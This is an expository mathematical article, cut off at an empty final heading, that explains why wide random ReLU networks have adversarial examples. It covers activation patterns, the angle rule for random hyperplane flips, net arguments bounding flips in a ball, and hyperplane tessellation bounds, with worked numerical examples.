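# Random hyperplanes, activation patterns and the adversarial robustness of wide random neural networks

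## What an activation pattern is and why it matters for small input changes

A neural network that sorts inputs into two classes turns a long list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into a single number whose sign gives the class. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, much smaller than the input, that reverses this sign. In many networks, each neuron is either on or off at a given input, and whether adversarial perturbations exist depends largely on how many neurons switch when the input changes slightly. If few switch, the network behaves almost like a linear function over that distance, and a small, well-chosen step can easily reverse the sign of a linear function of many variables. When the weights are random, one can calculate how many neurons switch.

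### From pockets to linearity

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the phenomenon to light in trained networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. One test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced a small network with two hidden layers from perfect accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image hardly ever hits.

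Their own measurements fit that picture poorly. A linear classifier, with no hidden layer, needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the deeper network, even though it divides its input space with flat boundaries and so has no pockets.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples come from models being "too linear, rather than too nonlinear". Their explanation starts with a linear model that computes the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of $n$ input coordinates, where the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every coordinate shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each shift increases the sum, which grows by $\epsilon m n$ in total. The effect on the output therefore grows in proportion to $n$, even though no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$.

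Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors pointed out that engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. An attack designed for a linear function should therefore work on these networks too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input once, then moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack caused error rates of 99.9% in a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several linear functions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

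This is good evidence that computing the gradient once is often enough to find an adversarial example. It is weaker evidence that the network is close to linear, since a gradient step can change the classification even when the function curves considerably along the step. A shift of 0.25 per pixel is also about four times the minimal change that Szegedy and colleagues had measured. The justification given is that MNIST pixels are practically black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily. To test the linearity hypothesis, researchers needed a setting where they could check it by calculation.

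### A random linear function

The simplest case has no hidden neurons. Let $f(x) = b\cdot x$, where $b$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Let the input $x$ have length $\sqrt d$, so that its coordinates are about 1 in size. Then $f(x)$ is a standard Gaussian variable, typically of order 1. The gradient of $f$ is $b$ at every point, and its length is close to 1.

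A step of length $t$ directly opposite the gradient lowers $f$ by $t\|b\|$. The distance to the nearest sign change is therefore $|f(x)|/\|b\|$. This is roughly $|f(x)|$, which is below 2 in about 95% of draws. So a step of length about 1 changes the sign, which is $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length. For $d = 10{,}000$, the input has length 100, and the step changes each coordinate by about 0.01.

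A step of length 1 in a random direction changes $f$ by only about 0.01, because its component along $b$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. Random noise would have to be about as long as the input to change $f$ as much as the aimed step does, which matches the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between noise and optimised changes. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives a general condition for linear functions. A nearby sign change exists when $\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|$ is much larger than $|f(x)|$, and a random linear function in high dimension almost always satisfies this.

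### The random two-layer network

Now put a layer of neurons between input and output. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\psi(w_2\cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here $k$ is the width, or number of neurons in the layer. Each neuron $\ell$ has a weight vector $w_\ell$ whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so its length is about 1. Its output coefficient $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. All neurons use the same activation function $\psi$, and the input again has length $\sqrt d$.

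The scaling makes each weighted input $w_\ell\cdot x$ a standard Gaussian. In the average of $f(x)^2$, the random signs $a_\ell$ cancel all products of two different neurons, leaving the average of $\psi(X)^2$ for a standard Gaussian $X$. By the same cancellation, the average squared length of the gradient is the average of $\psi'(X)^2$.

The two most important activations here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the sign activation. ReLU, defined by $\psi(t) = \max(0,t)$, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Both averages equal $1/2$ for ReLU, so the value and the gradient typically have size about 0.7, whatever $d$ and $k$ are. A sign activation outputs $+1$ if its weighted input is positive and $-1$ if it is negative.

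For ReLU networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so the choice of input scale does not change the ratio between the length of an input and the length of the step needed to flip the output's sign. This does not hold for other activations in general. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example $\psi(t) = \max(0, t-1)$. If the input is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, every neuron's weighted input falls below the threshold, so the output is zero and stays zero under a small perturbation.

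### Hyperplanes, cells and patterns

A neuron with weight vector $w_\ell$ is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane $w_\ell\cdot x = 0$ and off for inputs on the other. This hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space. It passes through the origin and is perpendicular to $w_\ell$. The activation pattern of an input is the list of the on/off states of all $k$ neurons, and a cell is a region in which the pattern is constant.

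Three neurons in the plane illustrate this. Their equal-length weight vectors point at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face centred on the origin, and each hyperplane is a line through the centre. The neuron pointing at 12 is on from 9 round to 3, the neuron pointing at 4 is on from 1 to 7, and the neuron pointing at 8 is on from 5 to 11. The three lines cut the dial into six wedges. With 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order 12, 4, 8, the wedge from 11 to 1 has pattern 100, and going clockwise the others have 110, 010, 011, 001 and 101. Neighbouring wedges are separated by a single line, so their patterns differ in exactly one entry. This change is called a flip. The patterns 111 and 000 never occur inside a wedge, because the three weight vectors add up to zero, so the three weighted inputs do too and cannot all have the same sign.

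*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) defines activation patterns and their cells for networks without biases (constants added to the weighted inputs). In higher dimensions, as in the plane, the cells of these networks are cones with their tip at the origin, and on the cell with pattern $A$ the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, $f(x) = M_A x$. In the clock example, adding biases can move the three lines off the centre so that they form a triangle, which gives seven cells instead of six.

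The number of cells grows quickly with the number of neurons. If a single hidden layer has $k$ neurons with biases and its hyperplanes are in general position, it divides a $d$-dimensional input space into $2^k$ cells when $k$ is at most $d$, and about $k^d/d!$ when $k$ is much larger. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) recall this classical count in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They also show that every cell of a ReLU network is convex at any depth, although the hyperplanes of deeper layers bend where they meet those of earlier layers.

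In a wide network, the cell around a typical input is too small to contain an adversarial perturbation. The distance from $x$ to a neuron's hyperplane is $|w_\ell\cdot x|/\|w_\ell\|$, roughly the size of a standard Gaussian variable, and the smallest of $k$ such distances is about $1/k$. With 10,000 neurons, the nearest hyperplane is around 0.0001 away, while the step that flips the sign of a linear function has length about 1. Any such step leaves the cell almost immediately, so the linear argument holds only if the function stays nearly linear across many cells.

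### What one flip does to the gradient

The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The gradient of the network is therefore a sum over the active neurons alone:

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell\,:\,w_\ell\cdot x>0} a_\ell w_\ell .$$

The input appears in this formula only through the condition under the sum. Since $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$ as well, the activation pattern is the network's only source of non-linearity. Now compare two inputs, $x$ and $x+\delta$. Every neuron in the same state at both contributes the same term to both gradients, and these terms cancel:

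$$\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell\ \text{flipped}} \pm\, a_\ell w_\ell ,$$

with a plus for neurons that were on at $x$ and a minus for those that were off. On the clock, moving past 1 o'clock adds the term of the neuron pointing at 4 and leaves the rest alone. The output itself doesn't jump there, because the switching neuron's weighted input is exactly zero at the line. A network of sign activations behaves differently. Its output is constant inside each cell, and a flip moves it abruptly by $2/\sqrt k$.

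Flips make the network non-linear by changing its gradient. If the move $\delta$ does not depend on the weights, the random signs $a_\ell$ make the $m$ flipped terms partly cancel, and their sum has length about $\sqrt{m/k}$. The whole gradient has length about $\sqrt{1/2}$, so its relative change is about $\sqrt{2m/k}$. When $d$ and $k$ are both 10,000, a fixed move of length 1 at right angles to the input flips about 32 neurons, or one in $\pi\sqrt d \approx 314$, and changes the gradient by about 8%.

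A lemma of Bubeck and colleagues shows how much the gradient can change while the linear argument still works. The path starts at $x$ and follows the line of $\nabla f(x)$ in whichever direction brings the output towards zero. If the gradient at every point on the path differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most a fraction $\rho$ of the length of $\nabla f(x)$, the slope of $f$ along the path stays within a fraction $\rho$ of its starting value. A step that would change a linear function by $\eta$ then changes $f$ by $\eta$, with an error of at most $\rho|\eta|$. Choosing $\eta = -2f(x)$, twice the change needed to bring a linear function to zero, puts the output within $2\rho|f(x)|$ of $-f(x)$, so its sign reverses whenever $\rho$ is below one half.

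The pattern may therefore change in many places, as long as the flipped neurons together contribute less than half of the gradient's length everywhere within a distance $2|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ of $x$. Counting the flips measures how far from $x$ the linear argument holds.

The estimate of 8% assumes a fixed step, but an attacker computes the step from the weights, so the signs of the flipped neurons need not cancel. In the worst case, all $m$ terms would line up and their sum could reach a length of about $m/\sqrt k$. Bubeck and colleagues address this by bounding the change in the gradient for every move in a ball at once. They prove that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example with high probability, for ReLU networks somewhat wider than the input dimension and of subexponential width. They present this as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

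### Why random weights, and what they leave open

Networks normally start training from random weights, and the relevant distributions for a random network are known exactly. Montanari and Wu, for instance, split the gradient into a part along the input and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the input has length of order $1/\sqrt d$. The perpendicular part has length of order 1 and, apart from its overall length, is Gaussian noise independent of the weighted inputs at $x$. The gradient is thus nearly perpendicular to the input, which is why a step along the gradient can change the output so much while hardly changing the input. They add that very wide random networks approach Gaussian processes and kernel methods, which have a large theory.

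A random network has not been trained to give correct answers, so an adversarial perturbation only changes the sign of its output. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Hanin and Rolnick provide some evidence that it might. In networks training on MNIST, they found that the number of cells in a two-dimensional slice of input space stayed close to its initial value over 20 passes through the data. But the number of cells does not determine how much the gradient changes from one to the next. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) points the other way, deriving a bound on adversarial vulnerability in which the influence of the initial weights fades during training. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training can reduce this vulnerability. A maxout network trained on both adversarial and clean examples misclassified 17.9%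 of new adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary version.

The most direct challenge to the linearity hypothesis comes from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019). In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, they give an algorithm that finds every point along a given line where a trained network changes from one linear piece to another. They report that clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, and on this and related evidence they reject the assumption behind the hypothesis. Different regions alone would not refute it, since a step of length 1 also crosses many hyperplanes in a wide random network, where the linear argument holds. They also report more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, though the number of crossings does not measure how far the gradient turned.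 Other papers propose different causes, with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) pointing to superposition, the storing of more features in a layer than it has neurons, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) to what it calls exponential misalignment.

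## How likely one random hyperplane is to separate two nearby inputs

A first-layer neuron flips between $x$ and $x+\delta$ exactly when its hyperplane passes between the two points. The weight vectors are drawn independently from one distribution, so for a move fixed in advance, the expected number of flips is $k$ times the probability that one random hyperplane through the origin separates the two points. This probability has an exact formula that can be derived without calculus.

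### The angle rule

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two points, seen from the origin. A Gaussian weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Now look only at the plane that contains the origin and both points. The hyperplane meets this plane in a line through the origin, and since no direction is special, every orientation of the line is equally likely. Turning a line through half a circle, or $\pi$ radians, takes it through all its orientations, and it separates the two points only while it lies inside the angle between them. Therefore

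$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

On the clock face used earlier, inputs at 12 and 1 o'clock are 30 degrees apart, so a random line through the centre separates them with probability 30/180, or one sixth. The number of dimensions and the lengths of the inputs and weight vector don't affect this probability.

Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), proved the rule by considering the sphere of possible weight directions. The directions that put the first point on the positive side and the second on the negative side form a slice of the sphere with angle $\theta$, shaped like an orange segment. This slice covers $\theta/2\pi$ of the sphere. The opposite slice, where the signs are swapped, is the same size, so together they cover $\theta/\pi$.

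They needed the rule for the maximum cut problem, which is to split the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Their algorithm first solves an easier problem, which assigns each vertex a unit vector and counts $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of an edge's weight when the vectors at its endpoints are at angle $\theta$. It then draws a random hyperplane through the origin and splits the vertices by side. The hyperplane cuts each edge with probability $\theta/\pi$, which is always at least 0.878 times $(1-\cos\theta)/2$. The expected weight of the cut is therefore at least about 0.878 of the maximum, whereas earlier algorithms had guaranteed little more than half.

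The ratio is worst near 134 degrees, so this application depends on wide angles. Small perturbations of a network's input involve angles of around one degree, where $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ shrinks like $\theta^2$ but $\theta/\pi$ shrinks only like $\theta$. Halving the move therefore halves the number of neurons that flip. For a move fixed in advance, the change in the gradient grows with the square root of the number of flips, so halving the move divides that change by only about 1.4, compared with 2 for a smooth activation function.

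### From angles to distances

Suppose the move $\delta$ has length $R$ and is at right angles to $x$. Since $x$ has length $\sqrt d$, the tangent of the angle is $R/\sqrt d$, and

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{R}{\sqrt d} \approx \frac{R}{\pi\sqrt d}.$$

This approximation gives the earlier figure of one flip in 314 neurons for $d = 10{,}000$ and a move of length 1. It is too large by a fraction of about $R^2/(3d)$, which is negligible for short moves.

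A calculation with the weighted inputs gives the same answer and is useful for comparison with cruder arguments. The move adds $w\cdot\delta$ to the neuron's weighted input $w\cdot x$, so the neuron flips if $w\cdot x$ lies between zero and $-w\cdot\delta$. The average width of this interval is $0.8R/\sqrt d$, and near zero $w\cdot x$ has a probability density of about 0.4. Multiplying the two gives a flip probability of $0.32R/\sqrt d$, where 0.32 is $1/\pi$ rounded.

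Moving straight away from the origin, or towards it without reaching it, crosses no hyperplane, because every hyperplane passes through the origin. If $R \le \sqrt d$, a move of length $R$ changes the input's direction by an angle of at most $\arcsin(R/\sqrt d)$, reached when the move is tilted slightly inwards from the perpendicular. The flip probability is therefore at most $R/(2\sqrt d)$ for every fixed move of length up to $R$. In high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to $x$, so the formula for right angles is nearly exact. The gradient is also almost perpendicular to $x$, but it depends on the weights, so the rule does not directly give the number of flips along a gradient step.

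If each neuron adds a Gaussian bias to its weighted input, the bias acts as one more weight, applied to an extra input coordinate that never changes. The rule then uses the angle between the two extended inputs. Bubeck and colleagues also treat biases this way, and allow only perturbations that leave the extra coordinate unchanged.

For a fixed pair of inputs, the neurons flip independently, so the number of flips follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a heavily biased coin. Plan and Vershynin (2013), in *Dimension Reduction by Random Hyperplane Tessellations*, treat the list of signs as a compressed record of a point, and recover the angle between two points from the fraction of signs on which they differ. In the same way, an activation pattern is a rough record of the input's direction, with one bit per neuron, and nearby inputs have similar patterns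 because they have similar directions. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, adapt methods from this line of work to bound how much the gradient differs between nearby points.

### A cruder bound, and what it costs

Bubeck and colleagues bound the flip probability with a threshold instead of the angle rule, in the first half of Lemma 9 in their preprint (Lemma 6 in the published version). A flip requires $|w\cdot\delta|\ge|w\cdot x|$, since a smaller change cannot reverse the sign of $w\cdot x$. For any threshold $t$, this inequality implies that $|w\cdot\delta|\ge t$ or $|w\cdot x|\le t$, so the flip probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

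They choose $t = R\sqrt{2\log d/d}$, with the natural logarithm. This is $\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations of $w\cdot\delta$, and the chance that $|w\cdot\delta|$ reaches it is at most $1/d$. For the other event, the density of a standard Gaussian is never above $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $|w\cdot x|\le t$ has probability at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,t$, or about $0.8t$. Rounding this up to $t$ gives

$$P(\text{flip}) \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{d}} + \frac1d.$$

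Leaving aside the small term $1/d$, the bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi\sqrt{2\log d}$, which is 12.6 for $d = 3{,}072$. A factor of 2 comes from ignoring the sign of $w\cdot\delta$, because half the time the move pushes the weighted input further from zero and no flip can occur. Rounding 0.8 up to 1 contributes another factor of 1.25. The remaining factor of 5 arises because the threshold has to exceed almost every value of $|w\cdot\delta|$, whereas the exact probability depends on the average value, which is about a fifth of the threshold.

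This hardly matters for the theorem. In the proof for wide networks, the bound on the gradient's change depends on the flip probability only through its fourth root, and the fourth root of 12.6 is about 1.9. Because of the extra logarithm, the theorem requires $d/\log d$ to exceed a constant times $\log^4 k$ (for a fixed probability of failure). With the exact rule, the same argument would only require $d$ to exceed a constant times $\log^4 k$. The largest permitted width would then grow like $\exp(c\,d^{1/4})$ for some constant $c$, instead of the $\exp(d^{0.24})$ that Bubeck and colleagues state. They mention that a modified proof can reach any exponent below 1/2, so the threshold does not limit their result.

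The loss can be more noticeable at a particular dimension. For a fixed move of length 1 at $d = 3{,}072$, the earlier estimate of the gradient's relative change, $\sqrt{2m/k}$ for $m$ flips, gives 11% with the exact flip probability and 38% with the threshold bound. Both are below one half, as the linear argument requires. For a move of length 2, the exact probability gives 15%, but the threshold bound gives 54%, which is too much. For that move, the threshold bound gives less than one half only when $d$ is above roughly 4,300.

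The threshold argument also needs much less symmetry than the angle rule. It requires only that $w\cdot\delta$ is rarely large and $w\cdot x$ is rarely close to zero, and one can often check these conditions separately when there is no exact formula. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, use the second condition in every layer of a deep network. They show that, with high probability, at most a fraction $1.6\alpha$ of the neurons in a layer have a weighted input smaller than $\alpha$ times its typical size. Their constant is twice the 0.8 above, which leaves room for random fluctuations in the count.

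### Hyperplanes that pass near a point

The second half of the lemma concerns the probability that a hyperplane passes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given point, so that some move of length $\varepsilon$ or less can cross it. At $x$ itself, the distance to the hyperplane is roughly the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, so for small $\varepsilon$ it is below $\varepsilon$ with probability about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon$, or $0.8\varepsilon$.

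Bubeck and colleagues state the bound for every fixed point $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\sqrt d/2$:

$$P(\text{hyperplane within } \varepsilon) \le 2\varepsilon\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{d}}\right).$$

The constant is larger because such a point may be only half as far from the origin as $x$ is. All the hyperplanes meet at the origin, so they are twice as dense at half the distance, which turns $0.8\varepsilon$ into $1.6\varepsilon$. (The proof gives the variance of $w\cdot(x+\delta)$ as at least 1/2, where it should be 1/4, but the constant 2 is large enough that the bound still holds.) The term in brackets allows for weight vectors slightly longer than 1.

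This bound lacks the factor $1/\sqrt d$ that appeared in the flip probability, because here the move may depend on the hyperplane. When the move is fixed first, a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to it, so a move of length $R$ typically brings the input only about $R/\sqrt d$ closer to the hyperplane or further from it. When the move can depend on the hyperplane, the best choice is to go straight towards it, which brings the input closer by the full length $\varepsilon$. For short distances, the probability in this case is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi d}$, about 139 for $d = 3{,}072$.

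This freedom applies to each hyperplane separately. A move straight towards one hyperplane is nearly perpendicular to most of the other weight vectors, so it barely approaches their hyperplanes. A single move therefore generally crosses fewer hyperplanes than there are near $x$, and bounding the flips for all moves at once takes a further argument.

### A worked example

This example uses $d = 3{,}072$ (the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image), $k = 10{,}000$ neurons, and a fixed move of length 1 at right angles to the input. The input has length 55.4, so the move is 1.8% as long and turns the input by about one degree. The figures in the table were calculated from the formulas above, not taken from any of the papers.

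| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flip probability | $\arctan(1/\sqrt d)/\pi$ | 0.0057 |
| Expected number of flips | $k$ times the flip probability | 57 |
| Standard deviation of the number of flips | binomial formula | 7.6 |
| Threshold bound on the flip probability | $\sqrt{2\log d/d}+1/d$ | 0.073 |
| Expected number of hyperplanes within distance 1 | $k\,P(\lvert Z\rvert\le 1)$, with $Z$ standard Gaussian | 6,830 |
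| Average distance to the nearest hyperplane | $1.25/k$ | 0.000125 |
| Average distance to the first flip along a fixed line | $\pi\sqrt d/k$ | 0.017 |

So the move flips about 57 neurons, usually between 42 and 72, and leaves more than 99% of the pattern unchanged. The threshold bound allows an expected 726 flips. General-purpose tail bounds are also loose here. Plan and Vershynin use one in which the probability that the flipped fraction differs from its expected value by more than $s$ is at most $2e^{-2s^2k}$. At 99% confidence, this allows an error of 163 flips in either direction. The binomial distribution gives an error of about 20, because its variance is small when flips are rare.

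The count of 6,830 uses the full Gaussian probability of 0.683, since the approximation $0.8\varepsilon$ is too high at distances as large as 1. More than two thirds of the neurons could flip under some move of length 1. A verifier has to rule out every such move, so it must allow for both states of each of these neurons.

The nearest hyperplane is much closer than these distances. For small $s$, each hyperplane is more than $s$ away with probability about $1-0.8s$, so all $k$ are more than $s$ away with probability about $e^{-0.8ks}$. The average distance to the nearest one is therefore about $1/(0.8k)$, or $1.25/k$, which in the example is one eight-thousandth of the length of the move. A move in a fixed direction is not aimed at the nearest hyperplane, so it travels farther before its first flip, about 0.017 on average, but this is still less than a fiftieth of its length. The chance that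 all 10,000 neurons keep their state over the whole move is about $10^{-25}$, so wide networks would almost never be stable if stability meant no flips at all rather than few.

Measurements agree with the dependence on $1/k$. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in randomly initialised networks of any depth, the average distance from an input to the nearest cell boundary is at least a constant divided by the total number of neurons. They also measured this distance at 10,000 sample points in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, and it stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons throughout training. The value of 1.25 lies inside that range, but this only weakly supports the constant, because the constant depends on the scale of the inputs. They also counted the cells along straight lines and found about one per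 neuron at the start of training. The geometry predicts this for the first layer, since a line can cross each hyperplane only once.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the distance to the nearest boundary is a rough lower bound on the typical adversarial distance, because two inputs in the same cell are unlikely to fall into different classes. The bound is reasonable, but it is extremely loose for wide random networks, by a factor of thousands in the example.

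## How many signs can flip anywhere in a small ball

The angle rule applies to a move fixed in advance, but an attacker chooses the move based on the weights. A guarantee against attacks must therefore cover the largest number of flips over all moves of length up to $R$, which can be much larger than for a typical move.

An attacker gains little by trying many moves chosen in advance. In the earlier example, with $d = 3{,}072$, $k = 10{,}000$ and moves of length 1, a fixed move flips about 57 neurons. The chance that at least one of a million such moves flips more than 105 neurons is at most a million times the chance for a single move, and that product is still less than 1%. This bound, called a union bound, works for any finite list of moves. But a ball contains infinitely many moves, and the attacker can compute one that wasn't listed in advance.

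### A grid over the ball

Bubeck and colleagues handle this with a net argument. They cover the ball with a finite grid, fine enough that every point in the ball lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a grid point, and apply the union bound over the grid points. They then have to bound how many signs can flip between a grid point and the points within $\varepsilon$ of it.

For a smooth activation function the last step is easy, because the gradient can't change much over a tiny distance. But the derivative of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1 at its hyperplane, so two points can have different gradients however close they are. At these tiny distances, which Bubeck and colleagues call the microscopic scale, they count hyperplanes instead of relying on smoothness.

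The first step is to bound the size of the grid. The grid covers pairs of a move of length at most $R$ and a unit vector, which gives the direction for measuring the change in the gradient. Both have $d$ coordinates, and at most $(10R/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ grid points are enough.

Next, take one grid point, and let $p$ be the chance that a given neuron's hyperplane passes within $\varepsilon$ of it. The lemma on nearby hyperplanes bounds $p$ by $2\varepsilon$, up to a small logarithmic correction. The neurons are independent, so the chance that $s$ particular hyperplanes all pass this close is at most $p^s$. There are at most $k^s$ ways to choose the $s$ neurons, which gives

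$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ hyperplanes within } \varepsilon \text{ of the grid point}) \le (kp)^s.$$

The union bound multiplies this by the number of grid points:

$$P(\text{this happens at some grid point}) \le \left(\frac{10R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2d}(kp)^s .$$

We still have to choose $\varepsilon$ and $s$. A finer grid makes $p$ smaller but adds points, and apart from logarithms the product varies like $\varepsilon^{s-2d}$, so refining the grid helps only if $s$ is larger than $2d$. Bubeck and colleagues take $s = 4d$, which turns the bound into $(26k\sqrt R\,\varepsilon^{3/8})^{4d}$. With $\varepsilon = R^{-4/3}k^{-4}$, the expression in brackets is $26/\sqrt k$, which is at most one half once $k$ reaches $52^2 = 2{,}704$.

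With probability at least $1 - 2^{-4d}$, fewer than $4d$ neurons flip between any grid point and any point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

The preprint of Bubeck and colleagues has the exponent $3d/8$ where the calculation gives $3/8$, and the proceedings version corrects this. Both versions give the final probability as $(26/\sqrt k)^{8d}$, although the substitution yields $4d$ in the exponent. This second error is harmless because Bubeck and colleagues assume that $d$ is at least $\log(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the permitted failure probability, and $2^{-4d}$ is then already below $\gamma$.

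### Why the bound is about d

For $R = 1$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the argument uses a distance $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-16}$ and a grid of at most about $10^{104{,}448}$ points. The expected number of hyperplanes within $\varepsilon$ of any one grid point is below $3\times10^{-12}$. Almost every grid point has no hyperplane that close, and the allowance of $4d$ covers the few that do.

In the example, $4d$ is 12,288, which is more than the number of neurons $k$, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes useful when $k$ is well above $4d$. With a million neurons, it is 1.2% of the signs. The part of the theorem that relies on this bound assumes a width of at least a constant times $d\log^2 d$, so there the bound is a small fraction of $k$.

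Could a better argument replace $4d$ by something much smaller? We can easily halve it, because whether a sign flips depends only on the move, not on the direction in which we measure the gradient. A grid of moves is therefore enough for this step, and the same calculation then gives $2d$.

For very wide networks, the bound cannot be far below $d$. Any $d-1$ hyperplanes through the origin in general position share a line. If that line runs through the ball, an arbitrarily short move past a point on it can flip all $d-1$ neurons. A finer grid does not prevent this. A rough count of these lines suggests that some run through the ball once $k$ exceeds the order of $d^{3/2}/R$.

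The $4d$ bound covers only the last, very small part of a move, not the flips between $x$ and a grid point at distance 1. Bubeck and colleagues don't need to count those flips here, because they bound the change in the gradient at the grid points directly.

### Tessellations that track distance everywhere

A separate line of research counts flips over whole regions. Random hyperplanes through the origin cut the sphere of input directions into cells, forming what is called a tessellation. Plan and Vershynin asked how many hyperplanes are needed for the fraction separating two points to match the angle between them, for all pairs at once.

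Let $K$ be any set of unit vectors and $\tau$ the error one is willing to accept. They prove that if

$$k \ge C\,\tau^{-6}\,w(K)^2,$$

then, with probability at least $1-2e^{-c\tau^2k}$, the separating fraction differs from $\theta/\pi$ by at most $\tau$ for every pair of points in $K$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Here $C$ and $c$ are fixed constants.

The result depends on the set $K$ only through its Gaussian width $w(K)$, which is the expected value of the largest $|g\cdot y|$ over all $y$ in $K$, where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussians. The squared width acts as an effective dimension. It is about $d$ for the whole sphere and at most of order $\log N$ for a finite set of $N$ points, however large $d$ is.

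A small ball around one input also has a small width. The directions of its points have a width of about $R + 0.8$, where the 0.8 comes from $x$ itself and the $R$ from all the perpendicular directions together. For $R = 1$ the squared width is about 3.2, so by this measure the ball is about as complex as an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, even though it lies in 3,072.

Because $\tau$ is an additive error, it can be larger than the fraction of neurons that flip. In the example, a fixed move flips a fraction 0.0057 of the neurons, and an error of 0.01 would be nearly twice that. The constant $C$ is unspecified, but if it is 1, the theorem gives an error of 26% of the neurons at $k = 10{,}000$, or 2,600 flips. The error falls to 0.0057 only at around $9\times10^{13}$ neurons.

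*Non-Gaussian hyperplane tessellations and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (Dirksen and Mendelson, 2018) reports that $\tau^{-4}$ suffices in place of $\tau^{-6}$ for every set, and $\tau^{-2}$ for the unit vectors of a subspace. The whole input space is a subspace, and its unit vectors have squared width about $d$, so the error in the fraction is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the error in the number of flips is of order $\sqrt{dk}$.

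A fixed move flips about $kR/(\pi\sqrt d)$ neurons. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{dk}$ gives

$$k = \frac{\pi^2d^2}{R^2},$$

or about 93 million neurons for $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$. Below a width of order $d^2$, this error exceeds the number it is supposed to control. The table shows how slowly it catches up, again with the unknown constant set to 1.

| Quantity, for $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$ | $k = 10^4$ | $k = 10^6$ | $k = 10^8$ |
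|---|---|---|---|
| Flips for a fixed move, $kR/(\pi\sqrt d)$ | 57 | 5,700 | 570,000 |
| Uniform error, $\sqrt{dk}$ | 5,500 | 55,000 | 550,000 |
| Error divided by flips | 97 | 9.7 | 0.97 |

Part of this gap arises because the error $\sqrt{dk}$ has to cover pairs of points at every angle, including right angles, where half the hyperplanes separate them and the count fluctuates most. Short moves flip few neurons, so their counts fluctuate less.

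The grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues can use this. If we apply a tail bound for rare events to the number of flips at each grid point and add the $4d$ flips of the last stretch, the largest count in the ball stays within a constant factor of $kR/(\pi\sqrt d)$ once $k$ is above the order of $d^{3/2}\log k/R$. This bound is calculated from their lemmas, and they don't state it themselves. At $d = 3{,}072$ the logarithm cancels most of the improvement over $d^2$, but in higher dimensions the improvement is large.

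### How far a cell extends

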